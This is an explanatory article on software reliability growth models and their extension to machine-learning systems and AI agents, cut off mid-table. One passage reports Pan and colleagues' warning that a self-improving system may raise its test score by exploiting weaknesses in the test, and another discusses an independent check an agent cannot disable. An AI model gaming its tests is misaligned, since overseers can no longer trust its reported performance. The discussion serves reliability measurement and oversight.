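The model that always forecasts twice the true wait has F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2μ), where μ is the true average wait. Substituting this for x in G(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² gives F*(t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ), which is the correct distribution. To make this correction, the analyst needs to know that the model has kept making the same error, but not what caused it.

In *Recalibrating Software Reliability Models* (1990), Brocklehurst and colleagues found in simulations that recalibration improved forecasts in a large proportion of cases. An analyst can also test it on the program at hand, because each recalibrated forecast uses only earlier failures and can be scored the same way as the original. In his contribution to *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), Littlewood calls it somewhat surprising that a tool for measuring a model's errors can also reduce them.

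Recalibration cannot help much when a model's errors change over time. If the model was too optimistic for the first 50 failures and has since become too pessimistic, the u-plot averages the two periods, and the correction may adjust new predictions in the wrong direction. A major new release could cause such a change.

### No model was best everywhere

Abdel-Ghaly applied these tools to ten models and 18 records of times between failures, many of them from John Musa's collection. He also adapted most of the models to failure counts and tried them on 11 further records. He concluded that no model was a universal "best buy". The ranking could change even within a single record. On one record, the Jelinski-Moranda model was slightly ahead of Littlewood and Verrall's early on but behind it overall.

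All the tools nevertheless showed that the Jelinski-Moranda model and its close relatives, including the Goel-Okumoto version, predicted poorly on most records. These models tended to be too optimistic, as Littlewood and Sofer had expected of any model that treats all faults as equal. The Littlewood-Verrall model and Duane's power law tended to be too pessimistic. Changing the estimation method did not fix the equal-fault models, so Abdel-Ghaly blamed the assumption that all faults are equal.

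Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, also reported that different models gave markedly different forecasts. Researchers kept inventing models, but Littlewood said in the 2025 exchange that the later ones had long seemed to him to improve accuracy only very slightly. He thought analysts could often do as well by applying several existing models and checking their forecasts.

All these results concern forecasts of the next failure or the next few. A manager planning a release needs to know how long the program will take to reach a target failure intensity, a point that may lie far beyond the data. Abdel-Ghaly warns that his techniques do not cover that prediction, and that a model may forecast the near future well without being able to make it.

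### Larger comparisons

Later researchers had more records but often used weaker tests. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò, 2012) compared the fit and predictions of eight models on fifty records from industrial and open-source software. For industrial software, the Musa-Okumoto model and an S-shaped model did best overall, but on only slightly more than half of the records. The Gompertz curve and the same S-shaped model did best on the open-source records, which came from just six projects.

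Mičko and colleagues did a much larger study, of 88 open-source projects. After excluding reports marked as duplicates, they had 383,788 bug reports from GitHub, and they fitted nine models to each project by least squares. The log-logistic model had the highest average R², at 0.979, and the delayed S-shaped model had the lowest, at 0.896. But the ranking depended on the kind of project. The delayed S-shaped model, for example, was among the better ones for system tools, and the Goel-Okumoto model's average dropped to 0.766 for databases. When Mičko and colleagues grouped the projects by number of faults, the models' rankings in the small, medium and large groups were almost unrelated.

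The study of the 88 projects measured only fit, and it acknowledges that a model with a good fit can predict badly. It summarises an earlier study of five open-source projects, by Rahmani and colleagues, in which the Weibull model had the best fit of three models and the worst predictions. The high R² values for the 88 projects are therefore poor evidence that anyone could have forecast their failures.

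Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, tried to improve forecasts for projects with short failure records. Companies rarely publish failure records that could be used to train a neural network, so Kim and colleagues simulated them. For each simulated project, they picked one of four traditional growth models at random, chose its parameters, generated a curve and added a little noise. They then trained a network designed for sequences on the simulated projects whose curves most resembled the real project's record so far.

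Training networks on simulated data improved predictive accuracy on 60 real data sets by up to 23.3% over the traditional models and by up to 32.2% over networks trained on real projects. These are maximum gains, so the typical gain may have been much smaller. Adding real records to the simulated ones did not necessarily help, and too much simulated data made the forecasts worse.

The method also inherits the assumption of a finite number of faults from the four traditional models used to simulate its training data, so every simulated curve eventually levels off. The training data contained no projects of the Musa-Okumoto kind, in which failures keep occurring at a slowly falling rate. The network may learn to recognise which of the four models a project follows, but it has no examples of projects that follow none of them.

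### The National Academies' verdict

In its 2015 study of defence systems, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, judged that software reliability growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development. This was mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability often does not improve steadily. The panel concluded that the non-homogeneous Poisson process, one of the leading approaches, often causes managers to make poor decisions.

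It also pointed out that by the time a team can measure the failure rate in operation, it is usually too late to correct the system cheaply. It added that many developers now work until a program passes every automated test, which leaves a growth model with no failures to fit. Passing those tests is weak evidence of reliability if they covered only part of what users do.

The panel preferred models that use measurements of the code and its development, such as how many lines programmers have recently changed, how complex the code is and how the organisation divides the work. In one study it cites, of a system at Nortel Networks, a model of which programmers had worked together picked out 20% of the files, which contained 58% of the failures. Such a model can show testers where to look before the program is running. It does not give the number of failures per hour that users will experience,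 and the panel says that before deployment nobody can directly measure a program's tendency to fail. A manager who needs a failure rate still has to observe the program in use or in realistic tests.

The panel judged the models more harshly than the results from City University suggest, where some models' forecasts were close to the observed failures on most of the records. They differ partly because Abdel-Ghaly was forecasting the next failure of a program already running, while the panel was concerned with managing a system still in development, when code, tests and hardware are all changing.

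### Why the forecasts go wrong

#### Repairs that add faults

The panel's main objection applies most strongly to models that assume perfect repair. Modellers can reply that a small proportion of bad repairs makes little difference. Even if repairs removed only 0.94 faults per failure, the lowest figure in Musa's projects, a program with 100 equal faults would fail about 106 times before all were removed, instead of 100. The Littlewood-Verrall model allows for the possibility that any single repair makes the program less reliable.

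Neither reply covers a repair that introduces a fault causing frequent failures. One new fault that causes a failure every day can outweigh dozens of successful repairs. The failure intensity then jumps, and none of the smooth curves includes such jumps. The analyst can refit the model after the jump but could not have forecast it.

#### New code during testing

Programmers who add features during testing also add faults. The usual remedy is to fit the models to each release separately, so that the code changes less within each dataset. Mičko and colleagues tried this with 29 releases of seven projects. The models with the highest R² ranked in the same order on releases as on whole projects. Under AIC, another common criterion, which penalises models for extra parameters, the log-logistic model ranked first on whole projects but fifth on releases.

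Dividing the record also leaves less data in each part. Mičko and colleagues excluded releases with fewer than 20 faults because the models fitted them badly. A team that releases software every week may never collect enough failures from one release to fit a curve.

#### Tests unlike real use

Derek Jones argues in Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) that models fitted to test data may have little connection with what customers experience. Managers want testers to find as many faults as they can at low cost, and imitating customers is probably a lower priority. The effect can be large, as with the Hewlett-Packard terminals, whose failure rates differed enormously between testing and the field.

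Musa proposed choosing test inputs at random in the proportions of the operational profile. The failure rate in testing then estimates the rate in service, provided the team knows the profile. Mičko and colleagues point out that many programs now send usage data back to their developers, which makes the profile easier to determine than in the 1980s. But a new product has no such data before release, and its users may change their habits afterwards.

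#### Missing records of use

The bug reports from the 88 open-source projects have dates but no record of how much anyone used the software. If people lose interest in a project and stop reporting bugs, a model fitted to the dates will count the drop in reports as reliability growth.

Counting failures against execution time, as Musa proposed, would avoid the problem, but few people publish such records. Littlewood and Jones, who disagree about much else, both complain of the shortage. Jones hopes to get better data from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. But the fuzzing researchers he writes to have recorded little, because they want to improve their fuzzers and aren't interested in estimating reliability. Even complete fuzzing records would describe generated inputs, which may be very different from customers' inputs.

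### A few faults cause most of the failures

The best evidence on how widely faults differ in how often they cause failures comes from IBM. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied nine large products with many thousands of years of combined use and estimated how often each fault would cause a failure for a typical user. About a third of the faults would each affect a user only once in about 5,000 years. These faults were discovered only because so many customers were running the software. With 10,000 installations, each would cause about two failures a year.

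In one product, about 4% of the faults had an average time to failure of 16 years or less, while 63% had an average of 1,600 years or more. A fault contributes to the failure intensity in inverse proportion to its average time to failure, so the 4% caused about 78% of the failures and the 63% caused between 2% and 3%. Repairing all of the 63% would have made little noticeable difference to users.

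Fixing a rare fault may even do harm, because the repair can introduce a new one. Removing a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures per year for each user. Suppose the repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years. On average, it then adds 0.002 failures per year, ten times as many as it prevents. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from fixing a small number of faults that cause frequent failures, which users find early in a product's life. For most of the faults found later, a typical customer would do better to install the fix only after the fault causes a problem.

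The equal-fault models unsurprisingly forecast badly when faults were this unequal. Littlewood responded with a model in which each fault has its own rate, drawn from a probability distribution. *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) describes his way of assigning the rates as rather ad hoc, but reports that the model fitted some real data sets better than other models did. In Abdel-Ghaly's comparison, it also tended to forecast best among the models that start from a fixed number of faults.

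Jones is still not satisfied that anyone has a good enough model. He regrets that researchers ignored an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan of Boeing, who had people write programs and then ran repeated sets of tests on them. Repeating the tests lets an experimenter measure each fault's rate directly instead of inferring it from a single failure. On Shape of Code, he also suggests borrowing from statisticians who work on the search for oil fields of unknown sizes, which resembles the search for faults of unknown rates. He has found the mathematics very difficult and is not yet sure it provides a solution.

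### Do patches use up the supply of security holes?

Most users come across faults by accident, but attackers and security researchers search for them. A security hole that ordinary users would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause a failure every day once an attacker knows which input to send. Adams's argument for leaving rare faults alone therefore doesn't apply to security holes that attackers are likely to find.

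Finding and patching security holes makes attacks harder if it noticeably reduces the number left for attackers to discover. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) used a public database of vulnerabilities to check whether reports of new holes in a given piece of software became less frequent as it aged, as they should if patching were having this effect. He found no clear evidence of a decline and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Because publishing a hole also helps attackers exploit customers who have not yet installed the patch, he doubted that all the effort spent on searching was worthwhile.

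Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a study of one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers are known for their attention to security. They used the project's records of code changes to work out when each vulnerability had entered the code, so they could follow the code from the earliest version in the study through seven and a half years and 15 releases. Researchers reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, of which 62% had been present from the start. According to the growth model Ozment and Schechter fitted, the rate of reports for these old vulnerabilities fell significantly, from about one every 20 days to one every 42. They estimated from the model that about two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities had been found.

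The two results are compatible. Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant rate, but they did not show that the rate was constant, and a database covering many products gives only a rough idea of when each hole first appeared. Ozment and Schechter had better dates but studied only one project, which was unusually careful. Patching an old program may not reduce its total number of reported holes very quickly, because new code can bring new holes. In Ozment and Schechter's data, the remaining 38% of the vulnerabilities, about 53, arrived with code that developers added or changed during the study.

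Neither study could measure exposure properly, because nobody knows how many hours people spent looking for security holes. If more people were searching OpenBSD by the end, the supply of old holes shrank faster than the reports suggest, but if people had moved on to other targets, the decline in reports would overstate the improvement. The estimate that a third of the original holes remained, any one of which could be enough for an attacker, is even less certain because it depends on where the fitted curve levels off.

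## What counts as a fault and a repair in a learned model?

A fault in a learned model is a region of inputs for which the model gives wrong outputs, and a repair is a change to the system that reduces failures from such regions. Both are harder to identify than in ordinary software. The programmer who corrects the pay machine's date calculation can point to the faulty line, and a team can count a program's faults by counting such corrections. A learned model has no such line, because its outputs come from weights that each affect the outputs for many inputs.

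### Regions instead of bugs

Suppose the car park replaces its tickets with a camera and a learned model that reads number plates. When mud makes it unclear whether a character is a B or an 8, the model gives the character a score and reads it as a B if the score is above a threshold and as an 8 otherwise. It misreads 60 out of 1,000 muddy Bs and 20 out of 1,000 muddy 8s. After the developers lower the threshold, it misreads only 20 of the Bs but 50 of the 8s.

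The change looks like a repair because it cuts the total from 80 errors to 70, but in a town where 8s are twice as common as Bs, it would raise errors from 100 to 120 per 1,000 Bs and 2,000 8s. Some plates are also so muddy that the two characters look the same, and no threshold can separate them all correctly.

Retraining changes a very large number of weights at once instead of a single threshold. This gives the training algorithm more freedom to correct errors in one region of the input space without affecting another, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior in distant regions stays the same. The developers may not know which regions have changed until they test them.

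It is also unclear how many faults the learned model has. The misread Bs could count as one fault, or as one for each typeface or each kind of dirt. The Jelinski-Moranda model requires a definite number of faults, so it has little meaning here. The Musa-Okumoto and Littlewood-Verrall models use only the failures and the exposure between them, so not having a list of faults does not rule them out.

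Failure regions can also lack sharp boundaries. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) treats a program as either failing or not failing at each point of its input space. This suits a plate reader with fixed weights, but many language models generate words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so each input has a probability of failure.

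An output may also be only partly wrong. Chen and colleagues have experts score each plan from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (definitely unacceptable), and treat the system as having failed once the sum of the scores exceeds a chosen limit. The same method could cover a chatbot's slightly misleading answers, although the failure rate would then depend on the scorers.

Some faults lie outside the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model then presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed. Deleting the old document would prevent the error without changing any weights.

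### How one repair affects the total

Hong and colleagues offer a formula that fits this picture. They suppose that several kinds of difficult event reach the system, such as unfamiliar objects, noisy data or deliberate attacks. If events of kind j arrive at rate λⱼ and cause a failure with probability pⱼ, the failure intensity is

λ = Σ λⱼpⱼ

A repair changes the probabilities pⱼ, while a change in the operational profile changes the rates λⱼ. Suppose the car park's developers retrain the plate reader on thousands of pictures of muddy plates, with the following results.

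| Condition | Plates per hour | Misread before | Misread after | Failures per hour before | Failures per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy | 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Dark | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Foreign | 0.5 | 20% | 22% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The retraining prevents 80% of the failures it targeted, but small increases elsewhere cancel most of the gain, so total failures fall by only 7%. A growth model fitted to the total would show a slight improvement, even though the machine has got worse for drivers who always arrive after dark.

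### Comparing the kinds of repair

Some kinds of change to a learned system fit the growth models' assumptions much better than others. The table compares them on four assumptions: that faults are countable, that a removed fault stays removed, that repairs add no new faults, and that the operational profile stays the same.

| Change | Countable faults | Lasting removal | No new faults | Same profile |
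|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter or rule | Yes, one per rule | Yes, while the rule stays | Nearly, but it may block valid cases | Usually |
| Narrower permissions | Yes, one per forbidden action | Yes, while the limit stays | Nearly, but some tasks become impossible | Usually |
| New prompt | No | Uncertain | No | Usually |
| Fine-tuning on reported failures | Only the reported cases | Uncertain after later training | No | Usually |
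| Retraining on new data | No | Uncertain | No | Often not, since changed conditions may be the reason for retraining |
| Rollback | Only failures that the last update added | Until the next update | No, old failures return | Only if use has not changed since |
| Replacement by a new model | No | Unknown | No | Often not |

#### Filters and permissions

A fixed filter on the model's output comes closest to a classical fix. Suppose a car park uses a model to read number plates. The car park adds a rule that rejects any reading that doesn't match a car that has entered, and asks the driver to type in the plate instead. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, test it and know which readings it will reject. It will keep rejecting them however often the developers retrain the model.

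The safety systems of self-driving cars use a similar approach. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, can avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A filter that is itself a learned model lacks this advantage, because its errors are also regions of the input space that can move with retraining.

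Even a fixed filter's effectiveness depends on the model it surrounds. As Zhao and colleagues note, changes to the learned core change the set of failures that the safety subsystem has to deal with. Suppose the plate reader misreads 3% of plates and the rule catches two-thirds of the misreadings, so errors on 1% of plates get through. Retraining then reduces the misreadings to 2%, but most of these match another car in the car park, and the rule now catches only a quarter of all misreadings. The system then fails on 1.5% of plates, even though the model has improved and the filter hasn't changed.

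The credit a filter deserves also depends on the definition of failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. That is sensible for dangerous decisions, but under this definition a filter could appear to improve reliability by stopping almost everything, so a team should also count the valid cases it blocks.

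Permissions resemble filters, whereas prompts do not. A company could write in a chatbot's prompt that it must never refund more than £100, or it could set a £100 limit in the payment system. The prompt makes large refunds less likely, but it is also part of the input to every other conversation and may alter those answers too. The payment limit stops every large refund, whatever the chatbot produces. Pan and colleagues accordingly want an independent mechanism, which the AI agent cannot disable, to check its actions. (An agent here is a system that carries out tasks by calling software tools.)

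#### Training again

Fine-tuning on reported failures looks most like ordinary debugging, because someone reports an error and the developers train the model to avoid it. But the report identifies only one input in a region of inputs that cause the error. The new version may read the reported plate correctly and still misread it from a slightly different angle. Later training on other examples may also bring the original error back. How often updates cause new errors has to be measured.

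Retraining on new data is often meant only to restore lost performance. Hong and colleagues note that a learned model's performance can deteriorate after deployment because conditions change. If the government introduces a new design of number plate, a number-plate reader will make more errors until its developers retrain it on the new design. The failure rate then falls, perhaps only to its former level. A growth model fitted to data from the months since the new plates appeared would show this recovery as steady improvement.

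#### Rollback and replacement

A rollback restores an earlier version after a bad update. In the Department of Defense's terms, it is a repair rather than a fix, because it returns the system to a former state. It removes the failures that the update introduced but brings back those that the update had eliminated. One statistical advantage is that the team can again use the restored version's failure record, as long as the conditions of use and the surrounding software haven't changed.

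Replacing the model is the repair least like a classical fix. The new weights need not share any of the old model's failure regions, so the old failure record is not reliable evidence of how the new model will fail. Users may also give a more capable model harder work, which changes the operational profile. Replacement can still be the best decision, and the new model may fail far less often, but the team needs new evidence to know that.

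### Failures that repairs cannot remove

If some plates are too muddy for anyone to read, the plate reader's failure intensity will not fall towards zero as it does in the earlier growth models. Hong and colleagues report that Bastani and Chen (1990), in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, address this by adding two independent Poisson processes. The first has a failure rate that falls as programmers remove faults, and the second has a fixed rate for errors built into the method, which debugging cannot remove.

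We can see the effect by adding a fixed rate, c, to the Goel-Okumoto model:

λ(t) = abe^(−bt) + c

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) + ct

Adding a floor of 0.05 failures per hour to the earlier example, where a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, gives the following results.

| Hours of use | Failures per hour, no floor | Failures per hour, with floor | Expected failures, no floor | Expected failures, with floor |
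|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 63 | 68 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 95 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 100 | 150 |

At hour 1,000, the plain curve is too low by a factor of about 1,000. Over the next 1,000 hours, it predicts almost no failures, while the program with the floor should have about 50.

An analyst would probably not notice the floor at hour 100, because chance alone often moves a count of 63 by more than five failures. Refitting the plain curve to the expected failures up to that point gives a = 113 and b = 0.0092, but its forecast for hour 1,000 is still too low by a factor of about 500. The difference becomes easier to see between hours 300 and 500, when the original curve predicts about 4 failures and the curve with the floor predicts about 14.

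The floor also changes the estimate of how much more testing a team needs. Under the plain curve, 360 more hours of testing after hour 100 would bring the failure intensity down to 0.01 per hour. With the floor, the same hours would bring it down only to 0.06. To get below 0.05, the team would have to change the method, for example by buying a better camera, because no amount of testing and fixing would be enough.

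#### One proposal in several papers

Zhao and colleagues knew of only one growth model developed specifically for software based on machine learning. They cite a 1993 paper by Bastani, Chen and Tsao, *A Software Reliability Model for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. Bastani and Chen had made essentially the same proposal in a 1990 conference paper. Both abstracts describe a Musa-Okumoto model modified to include failures from "intrinsic faults", meaning the limitations of basic AI techniques, and to accept outputs that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

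Chen and colleagues set out a later version in detail in 1995. They measure exposure in missions, each of which is a request to plan and carry out a task. The probability that a programming error causes a failure on mission i is

λ₁(i) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θi)

which is the Musa-Okumoto formula with missions in place of hours. They then add two constant probabilities, one for poor plans caused by the planning method's rules of thumb and one for missed deadlines. These are easy to estimate. If testers see three poor plans, the last of them on mission 25, the estimated probability is 3/25, or about one poor plan in every eight missions.

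The calculation works only if the testers can tell which failures came from programming errors and which from the method. Chen and colleagues could do this because they were studying route-finding programs that used known search algorithms, some of which are known to produce poor routes at times. When a learned model misreads a plate, the developers often can't tell whether more training data would have prevented the error. They would have to estimate the floor from the point at which the failure rate stops falling, which may take a long time to reach.

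The floor may not stay fixed either. Chen and colleagues note that a faster computer would reduce the missed deadlines. More training data or a larger model might also lower a learned system's floor, and a muddy winter could raise the plate reader's floor. The constant c therefore describes one method under one operational profile.

Models of ordinary software can also include a floor on the failure rate. In the lecture notes *Software Reliability and Safety*, Tian (2023) lists one in which the failure rate is a constant plus a term that shrinks by a fixed proportion with each failure. Such a constant is better justified for learned models because some of their errors come from inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the correct output.

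### Treating each update as a repair

Pan and colleagues propose keeping the methods of reliability growth but widening the definition of repair to include retraining, revising a policy, tightening a control, and updates that a self-improving system makes to itself. Developers would record the exact version running, test each change independently, and compare the cumulative number of failures, N(t), before and after it. For agents, they could measure exposure in task hours or in tool calls.

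This proposal needs only failures, exposure and version numbers, so it avoids the problem of counting faults. It also allows for repairs that cause new failures. If an update prevents ten failures and causes eight, the totals show two fewer failures. But performance can worsen in one region even when the total improves, as it did when the plate reader was retrained, so the record should also include the kind of input that caused each failure.

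The comparison is more vulnerable to changes in use. If an update makes an agent better at programming, its users may start giving it larger projects, and it may fail more often per hour even though it would do better on the old work. Pan and colleagues suggest including the tools, documents and memory settings in the statistical model along with the version, but this helps only with recorded differences. A more reliable method is to run both versions over the same period and assign tasks to them at random.

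Small improvements also take a lot of use to detect. If an update halved a failure rate of 0.02 per hour, a team would need about 2,400 hours of use with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. It would see about 70 failures across both. If the update reduced the rate by only a fifth, the team would need nearly 18,000 hours with each. A service running a thousand copies could collect 2,400 hours in an afternoon, if someone recognised and recorded the failures. A hospital using a single copy might not collect enough before the next update.

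A growth model reduces this burden by combining evidence from many versions, but it assumes that their failure rates follow a smooth trend. This approach is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' statement that evidence about a system expires when its model, documents or tools change. If the old evidence has expired, an analyst can compare two versions but has no basis for extrapolating a curve through them to a third. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that the latest change to a self-driving car may have broken the trend and sharply raised the failure rate, and that the model's forecast will not reflect this until the next failure.

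Pan and colleagues warn that when a system improves itself, an update may damage earlier abilities, and a higher test score may come from exploiting weaknesses in the test. They want people to confirm any important change a system makes to itself. They also acknowledge that no public dataset of field records yet links agents' failures to exposure and version, so nobody can fully test their method on agents with public data.

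The proposal is therefore most useful for keeping records and checking individual updates. It works best for fixed filters and permission limits, where developers know in advance which failures should disappear. When the whole model is replaced, the comparison is still valid, but it is between two different systems and gives little reason to expect a similar improvement from the next replacement.

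### Failures within a task

The same curves can appear in records of a system that nobody has repaired. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's work on a task as a series of steps, such as planning or calling a tool, that ends in success or failure, with a fixed chance of moving from one kind of step to another. When failures are rare, the model leads to the Goel-Okumoto curve.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 tasks, and at every step each unfinished task has a 1% chance of failing, a 9% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of continuing. About 100 tasks will eventually fail, and the expected number that have failed by step d is

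100(1 − 0.9^d)

This is a Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.105 per step. It reaches 65 failures by step 10 and 96 by step 30. The curve flattens because most of the tasks have ended, not because anyone has removed a fault. If the same agent starts another 1,000 tasks the next day, the expected curve will be the same.

Research on whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on can cause the same confusion. Most of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and plots their success rate against the time each task takes a person. Some analysts have concluded from the shape of these plots that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, declines during a task.

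Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the plots cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and it fails at a constant rate of 0.10 per minute on the hard ones and 0.01 per minute on the easy ones. The average rate starts at 0.055. After 30 minutes, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average rate for the tasks still running is about 0.016, although the rate hasn't changed for any single task. Under certain assumptions, running each task several times can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model.

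Even a real decline in hazard during a task would not be reliability growth, because the agent's version stays the same throughout the task. Studies of hazards within tasks measure exposure from the start of each task, while studies of reliability growth accumulate it across tasks and repairs.

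## Do retraining and patching remove failures without adding new ones?

Retraining or patching a learned model usually removes some failures and adds others. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. To find negative flips, testers have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results for each case.

### The new errors that an average hides

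Suppose a company retrains a model and tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update fixes 500 of the old version's 1,000 errors and adds 300 new ones. A growth model would reflect only the net change, a 20% fall in failures. Users will also notice the new errors, which make up over a third of the new version's 800 and occur in cases that used to work.

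The two accuracy figures are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 800. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would get wrong 8% of the 9,000 cases the old version got right, or 720. A count of 300 means that the versions share many of their errors, as expected for models trained on similar data.

Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, studied the wider problem of prediction churn, meaning the predictions that change from one version to the next. They focused on changes that cancel out, such as the 300 new errors and 300 of the 500 corrections. Such changes annoy users and make it harder to tell whether an update has helped. The company would need about 1,600 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 400 if the update had fixed 200 errors and added none.

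New errors do the most damage when people have learned where the old version fails. Suppose staff know a model well enough to catch all 1,000 of its errors. An update fixes 500 of these errors but adds 300 in cases the model used to get right. The model is now more accurate, with 800 errors in total. Staff still catch the 500 old errors, but they trust the model on the 300 cases where it is newly wrong, so the number of uncaught errors rises from 0 to 300.

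Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants worked with an AI adviser, learned when to overrule it, and carried on after an update. Some updates made the adviser more accurate but made the human and AI perform worse together. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 8,700 out of 9,000, or 96.7%. They then retrained models for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates.

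### Training a new version to keep the old one's successes

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising them during training. A training algorithm normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L + λD

Here D is the loss on only the examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight they receive. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ preserves more of the old version's correct predictions but leaves less freedom to correct its errors, so accuracy may fall. Milani Fard and colleagues had used a related method, training the new model partly to reproduce the old one's outputs, and reduced churn without losing accuracy.

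Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image recognition, which are pictures that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. When they replaced a small neural network with a larger one, the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from about 30% to about 25%. But about 4% of all the pictures were negative flips, so the larger network must have corrected the smaller one's errors on 9% or 10%. Yan and colleagues reduced the flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, with most weight on the pictures that the old one had classified correctly. Training it to imitate a group of networks reduced them further.

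None of these methods guarantees that a new version will still get right everything the old version did. They protect answers on the training examples, but users will supply other inputs. They also need a definite right answer for each example, and there often isn't one when a language model writes a letter or gives advice.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, many users complained that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

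In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tested non-primes, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed the default answer. In a revised test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a program would score by always giving the same answer. The two teams therefore disagree about how good the March version was.

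The programming result arose because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test treated those marks as part of the program. With the marks removed, June's code did better than March's. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found a change in behaviour, which people had mistaken for a loss of ability.

That distinction matters for judging how capable GPT-4 was, but it matters less to a company whose software ran the model's output directly. From June, that software would have failed on code that was otherwise correct. The same update could be an improvement for people who read the code on a screen, where the marks make it easier to copy.

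### Attacking and retraining an image classifier

In *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience*, Faddi and colleagues (2025) applied growth models in the laboratory to an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They attacked the classifier with two algorithms that alter pictures to make it fail, then retrained it repeatedly to restore its performance. According to Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, the experiment's records include the number of misclassified pictures in each run, the times of successful attacks and the percentage of attacks from each algorithm.

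Those percentages are covariates, meaning recorded conditions that may help to explain the failures. A common way to include a covariate x in a growth model, which Zheng and colleagues describe, is to multiply the intensity by a factor that depends on it:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) · e^(βx)

If x is the share of attacks from one algorithm and β is 0.7, a run with only those attacks has about twice the failure intensity of a run with none.

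The correction is important because a change in the mix of attacks can produce a false trend. Suppose one algorithm fools a classifier with 30% of its pictures and another with 10%. A run of 800 pictures from the first algorithm and 200 from the second should cause 260 misclassifications. If the next run has 200 from the first and 800 from the second, the expected number falls to 140, although nobody has retrained the classifier.

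Faddi and colleagues found that growth models with covariates described the misclassifications more accurately than models without them. The models with covariates could also track the classifier's performance as it deteriorated under attack and recovered with retraining. The study shows that a team can keep the kind of record growth models need, and that retraining can restore performance against attacks the team knows about.

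The close fit is much weaker evidence of a lasting repair. Misclassifications would also level off if the classifier had learned to resist only these two algorithms. To test for a lasting repair, an experimenter would try the final version on the attacks from the first rounds, on unaltered pictures and on a new attack algorithm. A real attacker would also change methods once the old ones stopped working, but a growth model extrapolates from the attacks already recorded.

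### When a better component makes the system worse

Many systems pass the output of one learned model to another, so a team can improve the first model and still get worse results overall. Wang and Machida demonstrate this with two examples in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*.

One system locates cars using a pair of cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the distance by which an object shifts between the left and right pictures, and a downstream model uses the resulting depths to find the cars. Wang and Machida trained two versions of the upstream model and then trained a downstream model for each.

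| | Original | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error, all distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |
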